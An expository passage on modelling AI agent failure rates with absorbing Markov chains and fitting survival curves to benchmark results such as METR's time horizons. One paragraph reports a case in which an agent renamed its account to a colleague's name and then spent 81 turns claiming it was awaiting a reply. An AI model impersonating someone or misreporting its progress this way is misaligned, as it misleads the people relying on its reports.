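Agents don't start in the quasi-stationary distribution, so we need a reason why they should approach it. Akiva Yaglom proved the earliest result of this kind in 1947, for branching populations. Darroch and Seneta dealt with finite chains, in discrete time in 1965 and in continuous time in 1967, and their argument requires two things of the transient states:

- They communicate, meaning that the chain can get from any of them to any other without failing on the way.
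- The chain is aperiodic, meaning that it doesn't move through groups of states in a fixed rotation.

Together these conditions guarantee that some power of Q has only positive entries. By the Perron–Frobenius theorem, Q then has a positive eigenvalue ρ that exceeds the absolute value of every other eigenvalue. It has a left eigenvector u (a row with uQ = ρu) and a right eigenvector v (a column with Qv = ρv), both with only positive entries. Scale u so that its entries sum to 1, and v so that uv = 1. For large n,

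Q^n ≈ ρ^n·vu,

where vu is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is v_i·u_j. All the other eigenvalues contribute terms that shrink faster than ρ^n. Multiplying by the starting vector gives

αQ^n ≈ ρ^n(αv)u.

Here αv is a positive number. When we divide by the total to get p_n, ρ^n and αv cancel, leaving u. The spread therefore converges to u from any starting state, and the hazard converges to 1 − uQ·1 = 1 − ρ.

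For r = 0.20, the eigenvalues of Q are 0.9945 and 0.7255. The larger one gives a limiting hazard of 0.55% and a long-run half-life of ln 2/(−ln 0.9945), or about 127 steps. If all runs started contaminated, the hazard would begin at 5% rather than zero, but by step 20 it would be 0.56%, compared with 0.55% for runs that started clean.

The starting state still affects how many runs survive, however long the task. Over long tasks S(n) is close to (αv)ρ^n, where αv is 1.02 for a clean start and 0.83 for a contaminated one. Runs that start contaminated are therefore about 18% less likely to reach any given long length, even though the survivors in both groups fail at the same rate.

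The table shows the hazard at each step and the share of runs that survive that step, with and without recovery.

| Step | Hazard, r = 0.20 | Surviving, r = 0.20 | Hazard, r = 0 | Surviving, r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.15% | 99.9% | 0.15% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 0.39% | 98.9% | 0.54% | 98.6% |
| 10 | 0.52% | 96.5% | 1.02% | 94.5% |
| 20 | 0.55% | 91.4% | 1.65% | 82.2% |
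| 50 | 0.55% | 77.6% | 2.45% | 43.0% |
| 100 | 0.55% | 59.0% | 2.83% | 11.0% |
| 200 | 0.55% | 34.1% | 2.98% | 0.6% |

If the chain is periodic, the hazard can oscillate forever. Suppose an agent alternates between writing code and testing it, and only a test can end the run, with a probability of 2%. If every run starts with writing, the hazard goes 0, 2%, 0, 2% and so on. This matters little for long tasks, because the hazard per pair of steps is constant. If the agent sometimes writes twice in a row, the chain is aperiodic and the hazard settles. In continuous-time chains, the hazard can't oscillate forever.

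The argument also assumes that Q stays the same throughout a run. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* checks this by comparing the observed times to absorption with those of the fitted chain. If they disagree, it recommends splitting the runs into segments before pooling their transitions. All seven sets of traces in its held-out test passed, but these came from controlled simulations, and the paper leaves raw logs from the agent benchmarks SWE-bench and τ-bench to future work. If the transition probabilities drift, the hazard can keep changing even when the proportions of surviving runs in each state have settled. On the slowing clock described earlier, errors, recoveries and failures all slow down together, so the surviving runs still approach 89% clean and 11% contaminated while their hazard keeps falling.

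### A snapshot and an average over time

Measuring the quasi-stationary distribution from logs requires counting how many of the surviving runs are contaminated at a given step. Averaging the share of time spent contaminated across runs that lasted, say, 1,000 steps would give too low a figure, because runs that last that long tend to be those that spent little time at risk.

Colonius and Rasmussen (2021) show in *Quasi-ergodic limits for finite absorbing Markov chains* that the long-run share of time spent in state i approaches u_i·v_i rather than the snapshot share u_i. With r = 0.20, the contaminated share is 9.1% as a time average and 10.9% in a snapshot. Multiplying the time average by the 5% risk would give a hazard of 0.46%, about a sixth too low.

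When r = 0, 60% of surviving runs are contaminated at any moment late in the process, but the share of time they have spent contaminated approaches zero as the length grows. A run can't survive long after it picks up an error, so the runs that last have been clean for nearly all of their history.

### Comparing the settling time with the lifetime

Every finite aperiodic chain whose transient states communicate has a limiting hazard, but the hazard may not be close to that limit at the task lengths where agents are tested. *Quasi-stationary distributions for discrete-state models* (van Doorn and Pollett, 2013) separates the question of whether a quasi-stationary distribution exists from whether it is useful for describing the chain before absorption.

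The distance between p_n and the limit shrinks by a factor of about |λ₂|/ρ per step, where λ₂ is the eigenvalue with the second-largest absolute value. The settling time constant is therefore

τ = 1/ln(ρ/|λ₂|),

the number of steps in which the distance falls by about 63%. We can compare it with the half-life, ln 2/(−ln ρ). If τ is much shorter, most runs should fail at a nearly constant rate.

With r = 0.20, τ is 3.2 steps and the half-life is 127 steps. The hazard comes within 10% of its limit at step 9, when more than 97% of runs are still going. With r = 0, the eigenvalues are 0.97 and 0.95, so τ is 48 steps and the long-run half-life is 23 steps. The hazard doesn't come within 10% of its limit until step 75, by which time 77% of runs have failed, so a constant hazard fitted to this agent would describe a stage that few runs reach.

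Recovery moves runs back and forth between states, so their distribution across those states settles faster. It also makes runs last longer. Even r = 0.05 lowers τ to 9 steps and raises the half-life to 54.

Méléard and Villemonais state the same test in continuous time, comparing the gap between the two leading eigenvalues with the rate of extinction. Their example is a random walk whose spread settles at a rate of 0.098 and which a catastrophe can end at any moment. When the catastrophe rate was 0.001, the walk's spread came within 0.05 of its limit while the probability of survival was still indistinguishable from 1. When the catastrophe rate was 0.5, fewer than one walk in three million survived to that point.

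Passing the test isn't sufficient, though, because the half-life describes only runs that have settled. In another of their examples, a population is limited to 100 individuals and its birth rate is 1.1 times its death rate. The spread settles nearly 1,800 times as fast as the settled population dies out. It settles almost at once if the population starts with 100 individuals. But when populations start with one individual, only about 9% are still alive by the time the spread comes within 0.05 of its limit, because a single individual's line usually dies out before it grows.

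The agent from the previous section that settles into safer work behaves the same way. Its hazard starts at 5% and takes about 70 steps to fall to within a tenth of its long-run value of 0.05%, even though its τ is under 10 steps. By then just over half of the runs have failed, despite a long-run half-life of nearly 1,400 steps.

The number αv measures this. It is the height at which the exponential part of the curve would meet the vertical axis if extended back to length zero, so an analyst can estimate it from a plot of log success against task length. It is 1.02 for the agent with r = 0.20, 2.5 for the agent without recovery and 0.50 for the agent that settles. A value near 1 means that about as many runs survive the early period as would at the long-run failure rate. Early deviations can still cancel out, so it helps to check the short tasks as well.

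Slow convergence is also harmless if the hazard starts close to its limit. In the random walk with a catastrophe rate of 0.5, catastrophes occurred at the same rate in every state, so the hazard was constant from the start. The distribution over states never settled in time, but this did not affect the hazard.

### The Aldous–Brown bound

For some chains we can bound the error of the exponential curve without finding the quasi-stationary distribution. Brown and Aldous (1992), in *Inequalities for rare events in time-reversible Markov chains. I*, consider the time T at which a chain first enters a given set of states. The chain must run in continuous time on finitely many states, all of which communicate, including those in the target set. It must be reversible, meaning that in the long run it moves from i to j as often as from j to i. And it must start from its stationary distribution π,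 the spread that the chain keeps if it runs forever. Then for every t,

|Pr(T > t) − e^(−t/m)| ≤ R/m,

where m is the mean of T from this start. R is the relaxation time, which is 1 divided by the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of minus the rate matrix. It measures how quickly the chain forgets where it began.

A failed run never restarts, so to apply the bound we alter the example by letting failed runs return to the contaminated state. This doesn't change the time of first failure for a run that starts unfailed. The states now form a line, with moves only between neighbours, and every such chain is reversible. With rates of 0.03, 0.20 and 0.05 per minute, and failed runs returning almost instantly, π puts 87% of its weight on clean and 13% on contaminated, R is 1/0.23, or 4.3 minutes, and m is 182 minutes. The bound is 2.4 percentage points, and the largest actual error is about 0.3 points.

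This π is close to the quasi-stationary distribution of 89% and 11%, and *Asymptotically exponential hitting times and metastability* (2014) explains that the two must be close when R/m is small. In *Stationary hitting times on vertex-transitive graphs*, Berestycki, Hermon and Teyssier (2026) sharpen the bound for all reversible chains, and for some highly symmetric ones their error terms are the square of the original ones.

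The bound requires reversibility, which is a hard condition for an agent to meet. An agent that usually plans, edits, tests and then plans again goes round this loop far more often in one direction than the other, so the bound doesn't cover it. The example isn't reversible either when r = 0, because runs move from clean to contaminated and never back. Chains that aren't reversible can still have nearly exponential failure times, but proving this requires other methods, like those in *Asymptotically exponential hitting times and metastability*, which don't assume reversibility. The bound also doesn't cover runs that all start clean, although in this example starting them all clean changes the curve by only about 2%.

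### States with no way back

When some transient states can't reach others, Q splits into groups of states, each with its own largest eigenvalue. Colonius and Rasmussen arrange Q in blocks to analyse this case. On long tasks, the largest eigenvalue among the groups a run can reach from its starting state determines the hazard.

The chain with r = 0 is the simplest example. "Clean" and "contaminated" are separate groups with eigenvalues 0.97 and 0.95. The hazard of a run that starts clean tends to 3%, because the run can visit both groups. A run that starts contaminated can never become clean, so its hazard stays at 5%. This chain has two quasi-stationary distributions, one with 40% of runs clean and 60% contaminated, and one with all runs contaminated. *Quasi-stationary distributions for reducible absorbing Markov chains in discrete time* identifies every quasi-stationary distribution of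 such chains.

If two groups in sequence have the same eigenvalue, the hazard still converges, but very slowly. When q and b are both 0.03 and there is no recovery, the hazard is 2.3% after 100 steps and 2.9% after 1,000, and its distance from 3% shrinks roughly as 1/n. The settling time constant is infinite because ρ and λ₂ are equal. Convergence is slow because a path through h groups that share the largest eigenvalue contributes a term proportional to n^(h−1)ρ^n instead of ρ^n, as Colonius and Rasmussen show.

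A one-way group can also make an agent look more reliable than it is. Wang and colleagues describe a run in which an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. An agent stuck like this is no longer working on its task, but an error log would not record a failure.

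Suppose that at each step a working agent fails with probability 1% and gets stuck like this with probability 1%, and that a timeout or crash ends a stuck run with probability 0.2%. After 200 steps, 36% of runs are stuck and fewer than 2% are still working. The hazard has fallen from 1% to 0.24% and is approaching 0.2%, the rate at which timeouts and crashes end stuck runs. Counting a run as failed once it gets stuck would give a constant hazard of 2%.

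### Pooled tasks never mix

Tasks of different difficulty form groups with no transitions between them, like the parallel phases in the previous section. The hazard pooled across tasks can therefore keep falling after the hazard on each task has become constant.

Suppose half of a benchmark's tasks come with good tests, which let the agent recover with probability 0.20 per step, and the other half give no feedback, so r = 0. The other probabilities are the same as before.

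| Step | Tests | No feedback | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.52% | 1.02% | 0.77% |
| 20 | 0.55% | 1.65% | 1.07% |
| 50 | 0.55% | 2.45% | 1.23% |
| 100 | 0.55% | 2.83% | 0.91% |
| 200 | 0.55% | 2.98% | 0.59% |

The hazard never falls on either kind of task, but the pooled hazard peaks at about 1.2% and then falls towards 0.55%. So a falling hazard in pooled results, such as the one Hamilton found in METR's data, is compatible with quasi-stationarity on every individual task. The agent's failure rate settles at 0.55% on only half of the tasks, and on the other half it settles at more than five times that.

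From step 20 to step 80, the pooled hazard stays between about 1.05% and 1.25%. An exponential would fit data from only that range well, but extending it to 400 steps predicts a success rate of about 1%, while the true rate is 5.7%.

If unconnected groups of states have exactly the same largest eigenvalue, the hazard still settles to a constant, but the distribution of surviving runs across the groups continues to depend on how many runs started in each. In *Survival in a quasi-death process*, Van Doorn and Pollett solve the continuous-time problem when the leading eigenvalue has only one eigenvector, up to scaling, but these groups don't meet that condition.

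A chain with infinitely many states may not settle, even if all the states communicate. Méléard and Villemonais show that a quasi-stationary distribution can exist only if the time to absorption has an exponentially shrinking tail from at least some starting states. Their counterexample is a population in which each individual leaves one child on average. The population is certain to die out, but the expected time is infinite and there is no quasi-stationary distribution. If the number of children has a geometric distribution, the chance that the descendants of one individual last n generations is exactly 1/(n + 1), which has the same shape as METR's logistic curve with β = 1. The hazard keeps falling forever, even without a mixture of easy and hard tasks.

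### Other routes to a flat hazard

Quasi-stationarity is only one way to get a constant hazard. The agents in the next table all have a hazard of 1% per step and a half-life of about 69 steps, with stages in place of steps for the agent that restarts.

| Route | Example | Constant from |
|---|---|---|
| Equal risk in every state | The agent fails with probability 1% at each step, whatever it is doing | The start |
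| Errors never repaired, clean end required | The agent makes its first error with probability 1% at each step | The start |
| Restarting stages | The agent errs in 5% of attempts and repairs 81% of errors before moving on | The start |
| Quasi-stationarity | q = 0.06, r = 0.20 and b = 0.05 | About step 10 |
| Opposite trends that cancel | Risk rises within each task, while the remaining tasks become easier on average | The start |

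For the agent that never repairs errors, the hazard is constant only if the grader rejects every run that ends with an error, as in the earlier example of hidden errors.

Cancellation sounds like a coincidence, but it can be exact. Let each task have a difficulty z, drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1, and let the hazard on that task at length t be z·λe^(λt). The cumulative hazard is z(e^(λt) − 1). Averaging over z works as it did for the gamma mixture with a = 1, with e^(λt) − 1 in place of t/b, and gives

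S(t) = 1/(1 + (e^(λt) − 1)) = e^(−λt).

The pooled curve is exactly exponential with half-life ln 2/λ, even though the risk on every task doubles once per half-life. Pooling could also produce a plateau in human mortality without any individual's risk levelling off.

The pooled hazard can stay nearly constant even if the balance is imperfect. If the hazard within each task is z·λe^(gt), where g differs from λ, the pooled hazard starts at λ and moves steadily towards g. If g is 20% above λ, the pooled hazard rises by only 20% over the whole curve, which would be hard to notice in a benchmark of a few hundred tasks.

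More data of the same kind would do little to separate these explanations. After 100 steps, the agent that reaches its constant hazard through quasi-stationarity has a success rate of 37.9%, against 36.6% for an agent whose hazard was 1% from the start. Distinguishing the two would take more than 5,000 runs. The other agents with a constant hazard per step have identical success rates at every length.

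These agents would respond very differently to the same improvement, however. Raising r from 0.20 to 0.30 lowers the quasi-stationary agent's long-run hazard from 1% to 0.75%. If the restarting agent repaired 90% of its errors instead of 81%, its hazard would fall to 0.52% per stage. The agent with equal risk in every state has no intermediate errors to repair, so better repair wouldn't help it. For the agent whose trends cancel, removing the easiest tasks from the benchmark would make the hazard begin to rise with task length, although the agent had not changed.

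## Fitting a failure-time model to benchmark results

Before asking why an agent's hazard has a particular shape, we need to know which shape its results support. This is difficult because benchmark results don't record when a run went wrong. If an agent fails a two-hour task, we know only that the run became unrecoverable at some point before the end, and if it passes, only that this never happened. Statisticians call these current-status data, meaning that each subject is checked once to see whether the event has already happened.

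### The likelihood

Let y = 1 if a run passes and y = 0 if it fails. Under a model with survival function S, a run on a task of length L passes with probability S(L) and fails with probability 1 − S(L). If the runs are independent, the probability of the whole set of results is

∏ S(L)^y × (1 − S(L))^(1−y),

with one factor for each run. This is the likelihood, and fitting the model means choosing the parameters that make it as large as possible. Suppose an agent passes seven out of ten one-hour tasks and we assume a constant hazard λ. The likelihood is then e^(−7λ) × (1 − e^(−λ))³, which is largest when e^(−λ) = 0.7, so λ is 0.357 per hour.

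The logarithm of the likelihood is usually easier to work with. If one model's log-likelihood is 1 higher than another's, the results are about 2.7 times as probable under the first model.

We lose some information by not knowing when runs failed. For a constant hazard, a standard measure of precision called Fisher information shows how much. With x = λL, a pass/fail result is worth

x²/(e^x − 1)

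of an exact failure time. This is 48% for a task at the agent's T50, and it peaks at 65% for tasks that the agent passes 20% of the time. For tasks that it passes 99% of the time, it is only 1%. A hundred runs on such easy tasks therefore fix the hazard about as precisely as one exact failure time would.

### Repeated runs and related tasks

The likelihood above treats every run as independent, which is wrong if an agent attempts the same task several times. GPT-5 always solved about a third of METR's tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A second run on a task in this range therefore often has the same result as the first.

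If ρ is the correlation between two runs on the same task, then n runs on it are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

runs on separate tasks. If GPT-5 has an even chance on each task in the mixed group, ρ is 2/3, and eight runs on one task are worth only 1.4 runs on separate tasks. Extra runs help to establish how hard a particular task is for the agent, but they say little about other tasks of the same length.

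Similar tasks cause the same problem. METR groups its tasks into families, such as making crossword puzzles of different sizes. Kwa and colleagues weight each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks. They compute confidence intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap, drawing families at random with replacement, then tasks within those families, then runs within those tasks, and refitting the curve each time. Drawing only runs would make the intervals too narrow because every sample would contain the same tasks.

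Even with this correction, the errors for different agents are highly correlated, as Kwa and colleagues point out. All the agents attempt the same tasks, so if the two-hour tasks happen to be unusually hard, every agent's curve will drop too early.

### Fitting a chain with the EM algorithm

Fitting a Markov chain would be simple if we could watch each run move between states until it failed. Suppose that across n runs we recorded the number that started in state i (B_i), the total time spent there (Z_i), the number of moves from i to j (M_ij), and the number of failures from i (E_i). The maximum-likelihood estimates would then be simple ratios:

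- starting probability of state i: B_i/n;
- rate of moving from i to j: M_ij/Z_i;
- failure rate in state i: E_i/Z_i.

We don't observe these quantities, so the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm replaces them with their expected values. It starts with a guess at the parameters. The E-step computes the expected counts and times given that guess and the results. The M-step puts them into the ratios above to get new parameters, then both steps repeat with the new parameters. Qiao, Surya and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multi-Absorbing Phase-Type Distributions for Right-Censored Competing Risks Data* that the likelihood never falls from one round to the next. The algorithm can still settle at a local peak, so it is worth trying several starting guesses.

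A pass is a right-censored failure time, which means that T is greater than L. A failure is left-censored, which means that T is at most L. *Fitting inhomogeneous phase-type distributions to data* explains that censoring changes only the E-step. Qiao and colleagues give the formulas for right-censored runs, which imagine each run continuing until it eventually fails. We can get the expectations for failed runs from the same formulas. If X is any of the counts or times above, its overall average is a weighted average over passes and failures, so

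E(X | T ≤ L) = [E(X) − S(L) × E(X | T > L)] / (1 − S(L)).

The earlier example with seven passes and three failures illustrates this with one state. The first guess is λ = 1 per hour. A run that passes a one-hour task would then last another hour on average before failing, or 2 hours in total. The formula gives an average of 0.42 hours for the runs that failed. The ten runs would therefore last 15.3 hours altogether and end in ten failures, so the new estimate is 10/15.3, or 0.66 per hour. The next two rounds give 0.53 and 0.46, and the estimates approach the correct value of 0.357.

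Giving the likelihood to a general-purpose optimiser is quicker for chains with one or two states. The EM algorithm is more useful for larger chains, and it lets the modeller choose which transitions to allow by starting the others at zero. Any transition rate that starts at zero stays at zero, as explained in *matrixdist* (2021), a paper on an R package for fitting these models. For example, starting with two phases and no transitions between them gives a mixture of two constant hazards.

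### Different chains with the same curve

Even unlimited pass/fail data can't always identify the chain. Take the clean–contaminated–failed chain, count a run as a success if it survives, and start every run clean. The survival function then satisfies

S(n + 2) = (2 − (q + r + b)) × S(n + 1) − (1 − (q + r + b) + qb) × S(n).

Since no run can fail at the first step, S(0) and S(1) are both 1, and the whole curve depends only on the sum q + r + b and the product qb. These three agents have the same sum, 0.28, and the same product, 0.0015:

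| Error probability q | Recovery probability r | Failure probability b | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 44% |
| 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 80% |
| 0.10 | 0.165 | 0.015 | 92% |

Their success rates are identical at every length, although one makes errors ten times as often as another. We would need logs of errors and repairs to tell them apart, or a grader that also fails runs with uncorrected errors.

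The problem grows with the number of phases. A general chain with m phases has m² + m − 1 free parameters, but its survival curve is usually a combination of m exponentials whose weights add up to 1, so 2m − 1 numbers are enough to describe it. A two-phase chain therefore has five parameters for a curve that can be described by three numbers, and a four-phase chain has 19 for a curve that can be described by seven.

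In practice, the data often can't determine even 2m − 1 numbers. Qiao and colleagues simulated 5,000 exact failure times from a chain with four phases and three causes of failure, then fitted chains with two to seven phases. Going from two phases to seven added 60 parameters but raised the total log-likelihood by only about 1. Justifying the larger chain under the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises extra parameters, would take a rise of about 255. The two-phase chain fitted the data nearly as well as the chain that had generated them.

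METR's benchmark has about 230 tasks and no failure times, so we should expect it to support a model with two phases, or perhaps three if the hazard clearly rises and then falls. Adding more states would require evidence from logs.

### METR's curve and the constant hazard

Kwa and colleagues combined 66 single-step questions that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, 97 longer tasks from the HCAST benchmark, and 7 machine-learning research tasks from RE-Bench. They converted each score to a pass or a fail, using a threshold based on human performance for continuous scores. They then fitted their logistic curve in log length by maximising a weighted version of the likelihood above. This curve is a log-logistic survival curve with slope β.

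The choice of threshold affects the result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's T50 was 59 minutes with pass/fail scores, but nearly 2 hours when Kwa and colleagues used continuous scores. They think the continuous version overstates recent models' horizons, because on most tasks it is easier to average a score of 0.5 than to reach human-level performance half the time.

In this data, the longer tasks also differ in kind from the shorter ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 100% of the single-step questions, 58% of the HCAST tasks and 4% of the RE-Bench tasks. Kwa and colleagues noticed a jump in success between the single-step questions and the longer tasks, which a smooth curve can't reproduce. Some of the apparent decline with length could be due to the switch from answering a question to working as an agent.

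In his 2025 essay on half-lives, Ord drew exponential curves over METR's results for six agents. He judged they fitted about as well as METR's curves overall, though better for some agents than for others. He considered the exponential the more plausible starting point because it has one parameter instead of two. He didn't report a statistical comparison but said someone should do one.

Ord also noticed that people's success rate fell more slowly with task length than a constant hazard predicts. METR's human testers succeeded on about half of 1.5-hour tasks. With a constant hazard, they would have succeeded on only 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%.

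### The Weibull reanalysis

In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. The Weibull's shape parameter, k, equals 1 when the hazard is constant, so estimating k tests directly for a constant hazard. The estimate was below 1 for every model, which means a falling hazard. For leading models, k was about 0.6 to 0.9, and for people it was about 0.37. METR released new data soon afterwards, and Hamilton reran the analysis in February and found no real change.

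Larger and more capable models had lower hazards overall, but their k wasn't systematically lower or higher, so their success curves extended to longer tasks without clearly changing shape.

Hamilton then compared the Weibull with METR's log-logistic curve. Each had the better BIC for seven models, and the log-logistic did slightly better in a hierarchical model of all the results. The two curves were nearly the same at success rates between 20% and 80%, where the data are most informative. Both have a falling hazard at the values of k and β that fit most agents, so the tie between them is not evidence for a constant hazard.

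When Ord gave up the constant hazard in February 2026, he wrote that a better fit alone wouldn't have been decisive, since adding a parameter always improves the fit. He found it convincing that k was significantly below 1 for every model. This consistency is weaker evidence than it looks because all the models attempted the same tasks, so a few unusually hard short tasks or easy long ones would flatten every curve. Hamilton got his intervals by resampling individual runs and reports that resampling tasks gave similar intervals, but neither method accounts for similarity between tasks in the same family.

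Hamilton suggests that people's lower k could mean they are better at correcting errors. A Weibull curve with k = 0.37 and a T50 of 1.5 hours fits the human results well, giving 22% success at 12 hours. But the human results pool people of different abilities, which could flatten the curve even if each person had a constant hazard. METR's payment scheme also encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early and move on to other tasks. Kwa and colleagues thought this caused many of the human failures, so the curve isn't a reliable measure of how people's risk of error changes.

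### METR's sensitivity tests

METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its fitting method in March by removing a penalty on steep slopes, which had made every curve slightly too shallow. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and METR says the penalty had generally lowered 80% horizons. Pairs of 50% and 80% horizons published before the correction therefore exaggerate how gradually success declines.

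METR also tried other curves, including the Weibull, a logistic curve that never exceeds 99.5%, and several smoothers that assume no formula. To compare them, it left out one task family at a time, fitted each curve to the rest and measured how well the curve predicted the results on the missing family. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all agents predicted best, but the Weibull and most of the other logistic curves did about as well. METR didn't test the exponential, so this comparison doesn't directly score the constant hazard.

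The success of the shared slope agrees with Hamilton's finding that k doesn't depend on a model's size, and it suggests that most of the differences in slope between agents are noise. If so, an unusual slope for one agent probably reflects the sample of tasks more than the agent.

A few tasks can have a large effect on the estimated T50. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and leaving them out lowered Claude Opus 4.6's T50 from about 12 hours to just over 7. Almost all of the difference came from the five RE-Bench tasks in the current suite. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, and its confidence intervals often extend by a factor of 2 in each direction. In METR's January 2026 post on the limits of time horizons, a main contributor to the original study complained that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

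METR's tracker still uses the logistic curve. Its update log through May 2026 lists several new models but no change of method after the March correction.

### The ratio of T80 to T50

An agent's two published horizons give a quick test of shape. For a Weibull curve,

T80/T50 = (ln 0.8/ln 0.5)^(1/k) = 0.322^(1/k).

A constant hazard gives 0.32, k = 0.8 gives 0.24 and k = 0.6 gives 0.15. The human value of k = 0.37 gives 0.05. A log-logistic curve with β = 1.22 has the same ratio as a constant hazard. We can turn the formula round to find the k that matches a pair of horizons:

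| Agent | T80 | T50 | Ratio | Matching Weibull k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, original suite | 15 min | 59 min | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, original suite | 27 min | 289 min | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, newer suite, corrected fit | about 70 min | 719 min | 0.10 | 0.49 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio is fairly close to 0.32, but the ratios for the two newer models are much further from it. After seeing Opus 4.5's horizons, Ord expected Hamilton's analysis to give it a k close to the human value, and he was puzzled when its k was similar to those of other models. METR's slope penalty may explain part of the mismatch, since it affected the published horizons.

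METR reads both T50 and T80 off the same fitted curve, so the ratio T80/T50 depends only on the slope β, and the choice of curve can distort it. The distortion is small in good conditions, such as when agents are tested at nine lengths, each double the one before, from 1/64 of T50 to four times T50. If an agent's hazard is constant, the best-fitting log-logistic curve then gives a ratio of 0.35, compared with a true value of 0.32. If the agent's success follows a Weibull curve with k = 0.6, the fit gives 0.16, compared with a true value of 0.15.

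Unexpected failures on short tasks distort the ratio more. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there flatten the whole curve. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its T50 fell from 12 hours to 9 and its T80 rose from about 70 minutes to over 2 hours, which raised the ratio from 0.10 to at least 0.22.

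Errors in task length also lower the ratio. If some tasks recorded as one hour take 20 minutes and others take three hours, the measured curve averages over all of them and declines more gradually than the true one. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about 3 of the true length, and that 80% of researchers' guesses are within a factor of 4.

If an agent has a constant hazard and true task lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, errors like those in single timings lower the ratio from 0.32 to 0.28, and errors like those in researchers' guesses lower it to 0.24. The agent would then appear to have a k of 0.88 or 0.80. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio of 0.25 is therefore compatible with a constant hazard and noisy task lengths, and so is the upper part of Hamilton's range for k. Errors of this size would not explain a ratio of 0.10 alone.

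METR tried to remove the effect of these errors by adding extra noise to the task lengths, seeing how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to no noise at all. It warns that the results are very uncertain. Working back from its adjusted horizons gives these ratios for Opus 4.6:

| Curve | T50 before adjustment | T80 before adjustment | Ratio before | Ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, own slope | 12.0 hours | 1.2 hours | 0.10 | 0.17 |
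| Logistic, 99.5% ceiling | 11.2 hours | 1.3 hours | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 1.1 hours | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Logistic, shared slope | 8.4 hours | 1.6 hours | 0.19 | 0.19 |

After the adjustment, the four curves all give a ratio of 0.17 to 0.20, or a k between about 0.63 and 0.70. About half of the apparent change in shape since Claude 3.7 Sonnet may therefore come from errors in task length. The ratio is well below 0.32, so a falling pooled hazard still describes Opus 4.6's results better, whether or not the hazard falls within each task.

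### Comparing four curves

A fuller test than the ratio is to fit several curves to the individual results. Four are enough for most benchmarks:

- exponential, with one parameter: e^(−λt);
- Weibull, with two: e^(−(t/s)^k);
- log-logistic, with two: 1/(1 + (t/h)^β);
- two-phase mixture, with three: w·e^(−λ₁t) + (1 − w)·e^(−λ₂t).

The mixture's hazard can only fall or stay constant, while the Weibull's can also rise. If the estimated k is above 1, it makes sense to add a chain with two phases in series.

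To see how well we can tell these curves apart, suppose an agent's true success curve is a Weibull with k = 0.6. We test the agent at the same nine lengths as before, with one run on each task. The table compares the true success rates at six of those lengths with the best-fitting exponential and log-logistic curves. It also includes a mixture in which 68% of tasks have a hazard of 0.32 per T50 and the other 32% have a hazard of 6 per T50. The last row shows how far each curve's expected log-likelihood over all nine lengths falls below the true curve's.

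| Task length ÷ T50 | True curve | Exponential | Log-logistic | Two-phase mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/64 | 94% | 99% | 96% | 97% |
| 1/16 | 88% | 96% | 88% | 89% |
| 1/4 | 74% | 85% | 72% | 70% |
| 1 | 50% | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| 2 | 35% | 26% | 35% | 36% |
| 4 | 20% | 7% | 24% | 19% |
| Shortfall per 100 tasks | 0 | 4.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

With 100 independent tasks, a shortfall of 4.2 means that the results are typically about 67 times as probable under the true curve as under the exponential. That is usually enough to reject a constant hazard. For the log-logistic, the corresponding factor is only 1.1, and we would need about 4,000 tasks to expect a shortfall of 4.2. Hamilton's seven–seven split is therefore unsurprising. Choosing between the two curves on the basis of such results would be a mistake, although the curves give very different 99% horizons.

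BIC makes the comparison fairer by charging for parameters. It equals

(number of parameters) × ln n − 2 × log-likelihood,

where n is the sample size and lower values are better. With n = 100, each extra parameter has to raise the log-likelihood by at least 2.3. The Weibull's expected lead of 4.2 over the exponential passes this test, but the margin is small enough that the exponential will sometimes win by chance.

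Treating repeated runs of the same task as independent can make BIC differences greatly exaggerate the evidence for a curve. Eight runs on each of the 100 tasks would raise the expected BIC lead from 4.2 to about 34. But if tasks differ as much as they do for GPT-5, eight runs on one task provide only as much information as 1.4 independent runs, so the lead should be only about 6. An analyst who treated all 800 runs as independent could find overwhelming support for a curve that happens to fit a few tasks well.

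Held-out likelihood avoids much of this problem. As in METR's comparison, we leave out a whole family of tasks, fit each curve to the rest and add up the log-probabilities it assigns to the held-out results. Extra parameters need no separate penalty because a curve that fits noise in one set of families will predict the others badly. Leaving out individual runs wouldn't work, since other runs on the same task would largely predict their results.

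The usual tables for likelihood-ratio tests don't apply when testing for a second phase, because the share w has no effect on the curve when λ₁ and λ₂ are equal. We can instead simulate many sets of results from the fitted exponential, with the same tasks and families and a realistic correlation between runs on the same task, and fit a mixture to each set. If the mixture often improves the likelihood as much for the simulated results as for the real ones, we have no good evidence of a second phase.

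Comparing predicted and actual success rates by length is also useful, because a curve can have a good overall score and still be systematically wrong. In the table above, the exponential is too high on short tasks and too low on long ones, which is the usual sign of a falling hazard. *How to game the METR plot* describes a different pattern for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which passed about 60% of tasks between 1 and 2 hours but none between 2 and 4 hours. METR's fitted curve was below the 95% confidence interval for the 1-to-2-hour group.

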